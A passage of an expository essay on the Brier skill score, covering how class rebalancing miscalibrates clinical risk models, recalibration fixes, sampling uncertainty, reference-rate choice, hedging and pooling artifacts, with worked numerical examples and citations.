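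The real population has not changed, however, and there the model now predicts an average risk of 42% for an event that happens to 10% of patients. REL is 0.108, RES is still 0.010, and the BSS falls from 0.11 to −1.09. In Murphy's formula, the correlation contributes 0.11, the excessive spread subtracts 0.09, and the wrong level subtracts 1.11. The AUC is still 0.72.

A model that has learned nothing useful from balanced data does even worse, because it predicts 50% for everyone. Its BSS is −1.78 if the event rate b is 10% and about −24 if b is 1%.

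Simulations confirm the size of the shift. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, fitted logistic regressions in 24 scenarios that varied in event rate, number of predictors and training set size. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. They measured the error in level with the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the log odds of every prediction to make the average prediction match the observed event rate.

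| Event rate | Median intercept after rebalancing | Intercept expected from the ninefold-odds argument |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

The last column is minus the logarithm of (1 − b)/b. At an event rate of 1%, an intercept of −4.5 means that the predicted odds were about 90 times too high. Without rebalancing, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC. Undersampling often reduced the AUC, which isn't surprising because, with 2,500 training cases and an event rate of 1%, it leaves about 25 events and 25 non-events to learn from.

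In *Tipping the Balance*, Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same losses occur with real patients and more flexible models, using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They invited the original developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class proportions changed, and tested every model on held-out data with the natural event rate. Each of the three methods raised the Brier score, with median increases between 0.029 and 0.080. The median AUC fell by 0.01 or less.

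Those pooled figures understate the loss of skill for rare events, where a small rise in the Brier score means a large fall in the BSS. The skill scores below follow from the study's Brier scores if the test cases had the same event rate as the whole dataset.

| Task and model | Event rate | BSS, original data | BSS, oversampling | BSS, undersampling | AUC, original / undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
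| Diabetes in Pima women (CatBoost) | 34.9% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Raised ketones (logistic regression) | 21.6% | 0.15 | −0.23 | −0.28 | 0.76 / 0.74 |
| Self-reported diabetes (neural network) | 13.9% | 0.18 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.83 / 0.82 |
| Coronary artery disease (logistic regression) | 11.1% | 0.10 | −1.04 | −1.15 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| Death in hospital with sepsis (gradient boosting) | 7.4% | 0.02 | −2.28 | −2.30 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
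| Death within 48 hours in intensive care (gradient boosting) | 4.6% | 0.23 | 0.16 | −2.53 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care (random forest) | 1.85% | 0.12 | 0.06 | −5.50 | 0.88 / 0.91 |

All seven original models beat the event rate. After undersampling, six of the seven fall below zero, and the rarer the event, the further they fall. The coronary model lands close to the hypothetical relapse model, which has a similar event rate and AUC. In the last row undersampling improved the ranking, the only such case in the study, and still produced the worst score in the table. (The table leaves out three datasets because their published Brier scores don't fit their stated event rates. For example, a well-calibrated model can't have a Brier score of 0.138 for an event that happens in 9.6% of cases.)

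Oversampling did little harm to the two intensive-care models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in simulations of six algorithms, reported in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. At an event rate of 2%, oversampling raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to 0.16, a BSS of about −7, but left random forests and XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, at 0.02. This is probably because deep trees separate individual training cases anyway, so extra copies of a case change little. The sepsis model also used trees, but its only predictors were age, sex and the number of previous episodes, so many patients were identical and it could not separate them. Undersampling removes the cases that would keep the predicted probabilities low, and in the simulations it gave all six algorithms Brier scores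 between 0.17 and 0.22, or a BSS of roughly −8 to −10.

Two of those six algorithms, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, rebalance the data internally. They overestimated risk even when Carriero and colleagues gave them untouched data, so a modeller can have this problem without choosing to resample.

The argument for rebalancing is that it sometimes improves ranking. Carriero and colleagues saw this for random forests and support vector machines at the 2% event rate. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested tree-based models on five public datasets and found that SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, while the Brier score worsened only from 0.111 to 0.114. Developers of clinical models still find such gains persuasive. *Identification of acute kidney injury after non-cardiac surgery by machine learning* reports that models trained on balanced samples did considerably better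 in a comparison, and that the developers then trained their final models on balanced data alone. A better ranking is useful, but the probabilities then need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities.

### Repairing the probabilities

Since balancing multiplies the odds by a known number, one can divide by it again. Let w be the share of non-events that undersampling kept. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the correction as

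corrected p = wp / (1 − p + wp)

For the relapse patients w is 1/9. Without any new data, the formula turns 79% back into 30% and 32% back into 5%, and the BSS returns to 0.11. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction of this kind in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and had the same AUC.

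The same formula can move a model to a population with a different event rate, with w as the new odds of the event divided by the old. This works only if people with the event have the same mix of characteristics in both populations, and so do people without it. SMOTE breaks that condition because its invented events don't have quite the same characteristics as real ones. Liu gives this as the reason the formula failed to repair gradient-boosting models trained with SMOTE, whose average gap between predicted and observed frequencies went from 0.090 to 0.096. But the gap was already 0.082 without any resampling, so SMOTE had added only 0.008 for the formula to remove. If SMOTE had barely shifted a model's predictions, dividing their odds would also push them too low. This may have happened on one dataset, where the gap grew from 0.035 to 0.082.

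The more general fix is to recalibrate the model on cases with the natural event rate. For logistic regression, re-estimating only the intercept can be enough. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this, the median error in level shrank to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling had left about 50 cases for 24 predictors. Models trained with SMOTE, and to a lesser extent with oversampling, also tended to be overconfident, which changing the intercept can't correct. Carriero and colleagues found that after the same adjustment all their models had similar Brier scores, although the rebalanced ones were rarely better calibrated than models that hadn't needed the adjustment.

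Platt scaling, a popular alternative, usually fits a logistic curve that converts the model's predicted probabilities into new ones. Phelps and colleagues prove that this cannot exactly repair a model whose predictions were correct for its undersampled data, because the error is a constant shift in the log odds, which a logistic curve fitted to the probabilities cannot reverse. Using the log odds of the prediction as the input fixes this. For models that also have other errors, they recommend replacing the straight line in the log odds with a flexible curve. Liu recalibrated the SMOTE models with Platt scaling on held-out data and cut the average gap, over both types of tree model, from 0.061 to 0.021. The Brier score fell to 0.108, slightly better than without SMOTE.

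Recalibration cannot restore the cases that undersampling removed, and it's hard to say how much their loss matters by itself. On a dataset with only 34 events among 2,417 cases, undersampling raised Liu's average gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a control model trained on about 50 cases did just as badly. But the control's cases were also balanced, which would have made its predictions far too high as well.

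### Yes/no answers scored as probabilities

The Brier score treats a bare "yes" as a probability of 100% and a bare "no" as 0%. Each right answer then costs 0 and each wrong one costs 1, so the Brier score is simply the error rate, e:

BSS = 1 − e / [b(1 − b)]

A model that only gives probabilities of 0 or 1 has a negative skill score once its error rate exceeds b(1 − b), where b is the event rate. For an event that happens half the time, up to a quarter of the answers can be wrong before the score falls below zero. At an event rate of 10% the limit is 9%, and at 1% it is just under 1%.

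A screening test can have an AUC of 0.90 and still have a negative BSS. If 5% of people have the disease, and the test detects 90% of them and clears 90% of everyone else, its error rate is 10%. That is above the 4.75% limit for a non-negative score, so treating its results as probabilities of 1 and 0 gives a BSS of −1.11. Those probabilities are too extreme, because only about 32% of people with a positive result have the disease, compared with 0.6% of those with a negative one. Using these two frequencies as the predictions gives a BSS of 0.25.

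Converting good probabilities into yes-or-no answers does the same harm. In a case study of ovarian tumours, van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted a well-calibrated logistic regression and tested it on 674 women, 140 of whom had a malignant tumour. With a cut-off of 50%, it identified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. About 17.5% of the answers were therefore wrong, which gives them a BSS of about −0.06 when they are scored as probabilities of 0 or 1. Versions trained on rebalanced data found 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours, but they also gave a "yes" to at least a fifth of the women with benign tumours. Scored the same way, their answers have a BSS between about −0.4 and −0.6. Lowering the original model's cut-off gave a similar mix of right and wrong answers and left its probabilities usable.

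A model that answers "no" every time has an error rate of b and a BSS of −b/(1 − b), which is −0.11 at an event rate of 10%. A slightly negative score can therefore come from a model that never predicts the event.

### Probabilities recorded for the wrong outcome

A model may give the probability of survival while the data record deaths as 1, or a program may read the column of probabilities for "no" instead of "yes". The score then uses 1 − p where it should use p. In Murphy's formula, the correlation changes sign, the spread stays the same, and the average moves from b to 1 − b. A calibrated model whose BSS should be r² gets

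BSS = −3r² − (1 − 2b)² / [b(1 − b)]

Reversing the predictions gives the relapse model a skill score of −7.44 instead of 0.11. When b is 50%, the second term is zero and only −3r² remains, so a better model gets a lower score. The AUC helps identify the mistake, because the reversal turns 0.72 into 0.28. Neither rebalancing nor a uniform shift in level can push a useful model's AUC far below 0.5.

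Either outcome can count as the event, as long as the predictions and the records use the same one, because the squared error is the same either way. Koch Andersen and colleagues coded survival as 1 in the sepsis data, where patients survived 92.6% of admissions. Rebalancing therefore made the predictions too low, with a calibration intercept of about +2.5, whereas undersampling the coronary data made them too high, with an intercept of −2.1. If the predictions and records use different outcomes, replacing every p with 1 − p fully restores the score.

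## Does a negative score mean that the predictions are useless?

EUMeTrain, the weather forecasters' page quoted in the first section, advises anyone with a negative score to use the standard forecast instead. Kattan and Gerds, who named the IPA, are harsher. They call a model useless if its score is 0 or less, and harmful if its score is below 0.

A negative score means that, on the cases tested, the predictions as issued had a larger squared error than the event rate would have had. The predictions may still contain information worth recovering, and even a good model can score below zero by chance in a small sample.

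### Why Kattan and Gerds call such models harmful

Kattan and Gerds start from a weakness of the AUC. They describe three models that are useless for telling one patient from another. One predicts the event rate for everybody, one gives each patient a random number between 0 and 1, and one assigns 0 or 1 at random. All three have an AUC of 0.5, but their effects in a clinic would differ. A doctor who sees a risk of 0 or 1 may withhold or give treatment with complete confidence, but will probably do nothing different after seeing the same middling figure for every patient. Kattan and Gerds therefore want a measure that ranks the random models below the constant one.

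The IPA does this. The table gives the expected scores if 0 and 1 are equally likely, and also includes a model that always predicts 50%.

| Model | AUC | BSS if b is 50% | BSS if b is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the event rate | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −2.70 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −4.56 |
| Always 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.78 |

Kattan and Gerds also ran simulations in which they trained single-predictor models on 1,000 cases with an event rate of 40%, 25% or 10%, and tested them on 200 new cases with a rate of 40%. As the predictor became less informative, the score of the model trained at 40% fell to 0, while the other two ended below 0. When the predictor carries no information, those two models predict roughly 25% and 10% for everyone, which gives scores of about −0.09 and −0.38.

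The models called harmful in these examples all use no information about individual patients. The examples show that uninformative predictions can score below zero. Calling every model with a negative score harmful assumes that all such models are uninformative, which is false. The undersampled relapse model had a BSS of −1.09, but undersampling did not make it any worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients.

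The argument about doctors doesn't fit the sign of the score very well either. Kattan and Gerds remark that a constant prediction of 50% might not prompt much action, but that prediction scores −1.78 when b is 10%. Whether a prediction does harm depends on what people do with it, and Kattan and Gerds themselves say that the IPA does not measure clinical utility. They also warn that the IPA is an average, so an improvement confined to a small group of patients may not show up in it.

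### What recalibration could recover

Perfect recalibration would raise the BSS to RES/UNC. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a study of solar radiation forecasts, calls this kind of quantity the potential skill score.

| Predictions | BSS as issued | Potential BSS |
|---|---|---|
| Relapse model with swapped labels | −0.58 | 0.11 |
| Always 10%, for an event with a rate of 1% | −0.82 | 0 |
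| Finley's tornado forecasts | −0.90 | 0.14 |
| Relapse model after undersampling | −1.09 | 0.11 |

Only the constant forecast has nothing to recover, and its score as issued gives no hint of that.

John Finley's yes/no tornado forecasts, made in the United States in 1884, are a famous example. In his talk *Do High Skill Scores Mean Good Forecasts?*, Mason (2007) reviews the counts. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. Of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, 23 were wrong. He therefore made 95 errors, whereas always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced only 51. Scored as probabilities of 1 and 0, his forecasts have a BSS of −0.90. Yet a tornado was about 33 times as likely when he forecast one as when he did not, and the AUC is 0.76. Reading his "tornado" as a 28% chance and his "no tornado" as a 0.9% chance would have given a BSS of 0.14.

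Kattan and Gerds compare two models, one with a better AUC and the other with better calibration and a higher IPA, and conclude that choosing by AUC gives the wrong model. That is true if a hospital has to use the predictions unchanged, but if it can recalibrate them, the model that ranks patients better may well be the better choice. Readers can judge this only if calibration is reported separately. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* (Mozumder, Booth and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports the IPA alongside calibration plots and the calibration slope.

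Recalibration adds some error of its own, because the frequencies have to be estimated from data. Suppose that a hospital has data on 100 earlier relapse patients, 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk. Estimating one frequency for each group adds about 0.0026 to the expected Brier score, which lowers the recalibrated model's BSS from 0.11 to about 0.08. If the hospital instead divides the same patients into 20 bins of five, the added error is about 0.016 and the BSS drops to −0.07. Recalibrating would then worsen the score more than many of the faults it could correct. With 1,000 patients in those 20 bins, the BSS would be about 0.09.

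The potential score can also be high by chance, because small samples tend to inflate the resolution. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, give the expected resolution of forecasts that are unrelated to the outcomes. If such forecasts use K different probabilities over n cases, the potential BSS averages (K − 1)/n. A forecaster with no skill who uses all eleven multiples of 10% from 0% to 100% on 50 cases can therefore expect a potential score of 0.20. The potential score needs an error bar, which can be calculated from the approximate variances that Siegert (2013) derives for the three terms in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*.

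### A demanding benchmark

Without information about individual cases, nobody can expect to beat the constant b. If the predictions have no connection with the outcomes, the correlation in Murphy's formula is 0 and

BSS = −[(average p − b)² + s_p²] / [b(1 − b)]

where s_p is again the standard deviation of the predictions. Every unskilled forecast except the constant b has a negative expected score.

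In 2004 the climate scientist Simon Mason objected that a forecaster who guesses at random and one who always predicts b are equally ignorant, but only the random guesser gets a negative score. Forecasters with modest skill can also score near or below zero and look unimpressive. Mason proposed a reference score that depends on the forecasts being assessed, so that unskilled forecasts would no longer have negative expected scores. But Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that a positive score would then no longer imply skill.

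Meteorologists call a score equitable if all unskilled forecasts have the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in 2008 that a proper score cannot have this property if, like the Brier score, it is an average of separate penalties for each case. Let S₁(p) be the penalty for predicting p when the event happens, and S₀(p) the penalty when it does not. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability q expects a penalty of

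qS₁(p) + (1 − q)S₀(p)

If the score is proper, this is lowest at p = q, so its slope there is zero. That has to hold for every belief q, which gives

S₀′(p)/S₁′(p) = −p/(1 − p)

Now take someone who predicts the same p every time. In the long run the average penalty is bS₁(p) + (1 − b)S₀(p). If the score is equitable, this is the same for every p, so its slope is zero everywhere:

S₀′(p)/S₁′(p) = −b/(1 − b)

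The ratio would have to change with p and also stay fixed, which is impossible.

A score cannot be both strictly proper and equitable. If a forecaster believes that every case has probability b, any other constant prediction must do worse than b on average under a strictly proper score, whereas all constant predictions must do equally well on average under an equitable score. For example, when b is 50%, every constant prediction has a mean absolute error of 0.5, so this measure is equitable at that event rate, but it is not proper.

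If the reference is the sample's own event rate, the proof covers the BSS only in large samples. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect the result also holds in small samples but have not proved it.

They would give up equitability and keep properness. They advise forecasters who claim skill to beat the best possible unskilled forecast, or else to drop the word "skill" and compare scores. For the Brier score, the best unskilled forecast is the constant b, which is the usual benchmark. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, had by then changed his mind and held a similar view. He wrote that all naive forecasts have zero resolution but only the constant b is also calibrated, so it is right that they score differently.

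I think zero is a reasonable pass mark for a claim of skill, but predictions that score below it can still contain information. Someone who forecast 100 tornadoes at random on Finley's 2,803 occasions would have made about 147 errors. Finley made 36% fewer errors than that, but 86% more than someone who never forecast a tornado would have made.

### Probabilities counted from a few samples

Some predictions lose skill because of how people calculate them. For example, weather services run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions (an ensemble) and use the share of runs with rain as the probability of rain. That share is a noisy estimate when there are few runs.

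Suppose there are m runs with no skill at all, each of which independently produces the event with probability b. The predictions then average b and have a variance of b(1 − b)/m. Putting this into the formula for unskilled forecasts gives

BSS = −1/m

A worthless forecast therefore scores −0.20 with five runs and −0.10 with ten. Ferro and colleagues show that nearly all of this loss is calibration error if there are many more cases than runs.

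Counting noise can also make a skilled model's BSS negative. Estimating a probability by counting m random draws adds p(1 − p)/m to the expected squared error of a case whose true probability is p. For a calibrated model, the average of p(1 − p) is the Brier score, so counting multiplies the Brier score by 1 + 1/m. The calibrated relapse model scores 0.08. If its developers estimated each patient's risk by counting eight random draws instead of stating it directly, the expected Brier score would be 0.09 and the BSS exactly 0. With five draws, the BSS would be −0.07. A calibrated model's BSS stays above zero only if it would be more than 1/(m + 1) without the counting noise.

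Müller and colleagues proposed in 2005 to give the reference forecast the same handicap, by drawing m random outcomes from past records and counting those. In 2007 Weigel and colleagues replaced the repeated drawing with a formula, which for a yes/no event amounts to

corrected BSS = 1 − BS / [b(1 − b)(1 + 1/m)]

Runs with no skill that produce the event at its usual rate, b, now score 0. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson in *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, an unskilled forecaster could still do slightly better by drawing the event a little less often than b when b is below 50%. If b is 20%, five draws with a 12.5% chance each give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.192 expected from five draws at 20%.

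A larger problem is overconfidence. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on "The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores"*, proved that the correction is unbiased for calibrated forecasts, then simulated ensembles whose runs agreed with each other much more closely than with the weather. For these the correction overestimated skill, and in the worst case its error was larger than that of the uncorrected score. This is probably because counting runs lowers the score only slightly when most of them agree, but the correction adjusts as if it had lowered the score by the full amount. Ferro and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this by subtracting the average of p(1 − p)/(m − 1) from the Brier score, where p is the counted share. It requires only two or more statistically interchangeable runs.

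These corrections estimate how well a model would do with unlimited runs, which is what its developers want to know. The uncorrected score is more useful to people who receive probabilities counted from five runs, because those probabilities include the noise.

### Bad luck in small samples

The scores so far have been long-run averages. In a real sample, a calibrated model can score worse than predicting the event rate for every patient if, by chance, more low-risk patients or fewer high-risk patients relapse than the model predicted.

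For the relapse model one can calculate how often. Take the constant's squared error for each patient and subtract the model's, so that a positive number favours the model. If the event rate of 10% is known in advance, there are four possibilities:

| Patient | Share of patients | Constant's error minus model's |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, relapses | 6% | 0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32 |
| High risk, no relapse | 14% | 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08 |
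| Low risk, relapses | 4% | 0.81 − 0.9025 = −0.0925 |
| Low risk, no relapse | 76% | 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075 |

The advantage averages 0.010 per patient, with a standard deviation of 0.0856 across patients. In a sample of 100 patients, the standard error of the average is 0.0856/√100, about 0.0086. Zero is therefore 1.17 standard errors below the expected advantage, and by the normal approximation the model scores below zero in about 12% of samples. With 200 patients, the standard error is 0.0061 and the share of samples with a negative score falls to 5%.

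The model's lead depends on a few patients. Among 100 patients, about six are high-risk and relapse, and if three of those six stayed well instead, the model would no longer be ahead.

A negative score from 100 patients is still substantial, though not conclusive, evidence against a model. If someone assigned the same predictions at random to patients who all had a 10% risk, the score would be negative in about 95% of samples, eight times as often as for the calibrated model.

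Reasonable predictions can have a Brier score above b(1 − b), and Hoessly lists the belief that they can't as a misconception. He simulated 5,000 samples of 300 cases in several settings, with predictions equal to each case's exact risk, and in some settings the score exceeded b(1 − b). Imperfect but reasonable predictions would normally exceed it more often. He also lists it as a misconception that a score close to b(1 − b) means a useless model. If most people's true risks are close to the average, even exact predictions will score about that much.

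Hoessly expects such cases to be fairly rare in medicine. He cites a review in which the median sample size for clinical prediction models was 1,250, although a quarter of the studies had about 350 cases or fewer. How reassuring these sample sizes are depends on how much skill the model has. The second row below is for a weaker but still calibrated model, which gives a fifth of patients a risk of 16% and the rest 8.5%.

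| True BSS | 100 patients | 200 patients | 353 patients | 1,250 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 12% | 5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 27% | 21% | 7% |

Each percentage is the chance of a negative score. For a model with a little real skill, the sign of its score is unreliable even in a study of typical size.

### Intervals for the score

Hoessly recommends reporting a bootstrap interval. The analyst draws n cases at random from the n available, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. Each prediction stays with its outcome. The analyst calculates the BSS of the new sample, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the relapse model, a typical sample of 100 patients would give an interval from about −0.08 to 0.30.

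The model and the reference should be scored on the same cases in each resample. A sample with many relapses raises both Brier scores, and the shared increase cancels in the difference. With 100 patients, the standard error of the relapse model's Brier score is 0.020 and that of the constant's is 0.024. Treating the two scores as independent would give the difference a standard error of 0.031, nearly four times the correct 0.0086. For the same reason, Mason (2008) recommends intervals for the difference when comparing two forecasters.

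Formulas can replace the resampling. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino (2008) derived them for both the BS and the BSS in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*. The manual for METplus, a weather verification package, uses their Brier score formula in *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*. That formula is essentially the variance of the individual squared errors divided by n.

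A p-value is a poor substitute for an interval. The usual permutation test shuffles the outcomes and counts how often the shuffled score is better than the real one. Mason gives an example with two forecasters and two days, where the event happens only on the second day. One forecaster predicts 10% and 90%, and the other predicts 20% and 80%. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.04, but their p-values are identical because the test depends on the order of the predictions, not their calibration. Finley's forecasts pass easily. Using slightly rounded counts, Mason puts the probability of getting so many hits by luck at about 10⁻³². The test confirms that Finley's forecasts contained information, which is possible even with a negative BSS.

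Both the simple bootstrap and the simple formulas assume that cases are independent. Patients usually are, at least roughly, but consecutive days of weather or quarters of economic data are not. If a forecaster's advantage on one day has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, and the correlation halves with each further day, 300 days give only about as precise an estimate as 100 independent days. Intervals that ignore this are too narrow. *Asymptotic Variance of Brier (Skill) Score in the Presence of Serial Correlation* (2015) finds the same in simulations and in a macroeconomic application, and derives variances that account for the correlation. A bootstrap can preserve most of the dependence by resampling blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

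Kattan and Gerds's example shows why the interval matters. They predicted whether prostate cancer would progress within a year, using seven variables, and tested the model on 80 patients. The Brier score was 0.162, compared with 0.174 for the constant, which gives an IPA of 7.3%. They note that the results depended considerably on how they split the data. With only 80 patients, the standard error was probably not much smaller than the score itself, so a different split could easily have produced a model they would have had to call harmful.

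### Wheatcroft's case against skill scores

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, would report the plain difference between the two Brier scores instead of the BSS.

One of his complaints is that nobody can reach a perfect score, since even a flawless weather model starts from imperfect observations. This is a fair warning about the size of the score, but it doesn't affect the sign, because zero means the predictions did as well as the reference, whatever the maximum is.

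Wheatcroft also shows that dividing one noisy average by another introduces bias. In his example, two equally good forecasters predict a quantity with independent, normally distributed errors. The ratio of their mean squared errors over N forecasts averages N/(N − 2), so the expected skill score is −2/(N − 2), or −0.25 for ten forecasts. He also found a bias when he simulated Brier scores for two equally good sets of probabilities. The bias is much smaller when the reference is the event rate. If b is known beforehand, the denominator is fixed and there is no bias. If b comes from the sample, someone who always predicts the true rate scores about −1/n on average, which is −0.01 for 100 cases. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so in any sample the BSS is negative exactly when Wheatcroft's difference favours the reference.

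His remaining objection is that a percentage of squared error means little to anyone. Readers can easily picture a 25% cut in the average distance between forecast and outcome, but not in the average squared distance. The plain difference is no easier to picture, though, and like the raw Brier score, it means little to a reader who doesn't know the event rate.

An author can give both. For a typical sample of 100 relapse patients, the entry would read: Brier score 0.080, constant 0.090, difference 0.010 (95% interval −0.007 to 0.027), BSS 0.11.

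## Which event rate should the model be compared with?

Most of the examples so far have used the event rate of the test cases as the reference forecast. An evaluator could also use the rate in the model's training data, a rate from years of earlier records, or a separate rate for each hospital, season or type of question. The choice of rate can change whether the skill score is positive or negative.

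A reference that predicts a fixed rate r for every case has a Brier score of b(1 − b) + (r − b)², by the formula in the first section. This score is smallest when r equals b, the test cases' own event rate, so using that rate as the reference gives a model the lowest BSS of any constant.

Suppose a relapse model was developed at a hospital with sicker patients, 25% of whom relapsed. It predicts 45% for high-risk patients and 20% for the others. A second hospital uses it on the 1,000 patients from the earlier sections, whose true risks are 30% and 5%. Every prediction is 15 percentage points too high, and the Brier score is 0.1025.

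| Reference forecast | r | BS of the reference | BSS of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate among the test patients | 10% | 0.0900 | −0.14 |
| Second hospital's rate in earlier years | 13% | 0.0909 | −0.13 |
| Rate in the training data | 25% | 0.1125 | 0.09 |

The model still beats the training rate because both are 15 points too high on average, which adds the same 0.0225 to each Brier score. This shows that the model learned something beyond the average of its training data. But the second hospital has its own records, and its usual relapse rate would give it better predictions than the unchanged model.

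### A rate known only afterwards

Brier recognized that nobody could have issued the test sample's event rate as a forecast. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* points out that this rate is also perfectly calibrated by definition. This advantage is negligible in a large sample from a stable population, but it matters when the event rate changes unexpectedly. If relapses jump from 10% to 20% in the test year, predicting 10% for everyone gives a skill score of −0.06, although nobody without information about individual patients had grounds to predict anything else.

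A rate from earlier records avoids this problem, and it can be specific to a place and date. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on Independence Day from a smoothed record of past July 4 temperatures.

Old records can make the reference too easy to beat, however. Suppose that "warm" means the warmest third of past years, but warm seasons now occur 45% of the time. Someone who always predicts 45% has a skill score of 0.05 against the historical rate of one third, just by knowing that the climate has warmed.

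### Hedging

A small example shows how a BSS based on the sample's own event rate can reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster is scored on four days and is already certain, correctly, that one will be wet and two dry. For the fourth day, the forecaster thinks rain has a 50% chance. If it rains, b is 1/2 and b(1 − b) is 0.25. If it stays dry, b is 1/4 and b(1 − b) is 0.1875, so the same squared error costs a third more. Reporting p for the fourth day gives an expected BSS of

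1 − [0.5(1 − p)² + 0.5 × (4/3)p²]

An honest 50% gives 0.708, while 43% gives 0.714. The forecaster gains by leaning towards the outcome that would make the denominator smaller.

One day matters much less in a longer series. If the forecaster were certain about 99 other days, 33 of them wet, the best report for the last day would be 49.6%. Murphy showed in 1973 that the score is improper, but he found that the hedging was usually modest and considered the score approximately strictly proper for 100 or more forecasts.

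Murphy found that hedging can be considerable if the evaluator calculates a skill score for each forecast separately. With a reference of 10%, the reference's squared error is 0.81 for a patient who relapses and 0.01 for one who doesn't. Dividing by these values makes the same squared error count 81 times as much for a patient who stays well as for one who relapses. A forecaster who believes a patient's risk is 30% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%. *Kairosis* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, calculates skill scores question by question and notes that for yes/no events such scores are strictly proper only if the reference is 50%.

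The BSS can still be improper when r comes from other data. Jolliffe and Stephenson call it proper in that case because they fix the reference score at r(1 − r). If the evaluator instead uses r's actual Brier score on the test cases, the denominator still depends on the outcomes. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) therefore treats percentage improvement over a historical rate as improper. It describes an alternative that Winkler proposed in 1994, which replaces the average reference score in the denominator with a separate weight for each forecast.

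Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them avoids the problem. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, subtracts the agent's Brier score from that of the market price. The agent's forecast doesn't affect the market's score, so the difference is strictly proper.

### False skill from pooling

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. The best anyone can do is draw forecasts at random from the local climate. On one island the average temperature is above zero, and on the other it is equally far below. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero. They simulated 40,000 days on each island, calculated each day's probability from 100 random draws, and compared the forecasts with the pooled event rate of 50%.

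These forecasts should have no skill, but their BSS rose steadily as the two islands' climates became more different. When each island's average is one standard deviation from zero, the event happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. The forecasts then have a BSS of about 0.46.

The same thing can happen with patients. Suppose two hospitals of equal size have event rates of 5% and 45%, and a model predicts each hospital's rate for all its patients. Predicting the pooled rate of 25% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The model's Brier score is the average of the two hospitals' scores, 0.0475 and 0.2475, which is 0.1475. The model has a BSS of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.77, even though it cannot distinguish between patients in the same hospital.

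To see where the 0.21 comes from, let w_g be the share of cases in group g and b_g the group's event rate. Then

b(1 − b) = Σ w_g b_g(1 − b_g) + Σ w_g (b_g − b)²

Predicting each group's rate removes the second sum, which here is 0.04, and 0.04/0.1875 is 0.21.

Whether this skill is false depends on who uses the model, because the pooled rate is a fair reference only for people who would otherwise have to rely on it. A health authority that has to divide beds between the hospitals, and doesn't know that their rates differ, would learn something useful from the model. A doctor in either hospital would learn nothing, and neither would the islanders, who know their own climate.

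Pooling can also hide a negative score in every group. If the model predicts 15% for the first hospital and 35% for the second, its pooled BSS is 0.16, but it scores −0.21 within the first hospital and −0.04 within the second. Hamill and Juras relate their examples to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data weakens or reverses within each group. They add that inflated scores make it harder to compare models, since good and mediocre forecasts both look excellent.

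The inflation can be large. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes/no forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rain frequencies separately and averaged the results.

The problem with the two islands also occurs in medicine. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed attempts to infer people's mood or stress from smartphone data. For some mood measures, guessing each person's own average every day accounts for over 80% of the variance in the population. A model that has learned only who tends to be cheerful therefore looks impressive when compared with the population average. About 77% of the studies they reviewed made no comparison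 with personal averages. They propose reporting "user lift", the error of the personal average minus the error of the model, for each person.

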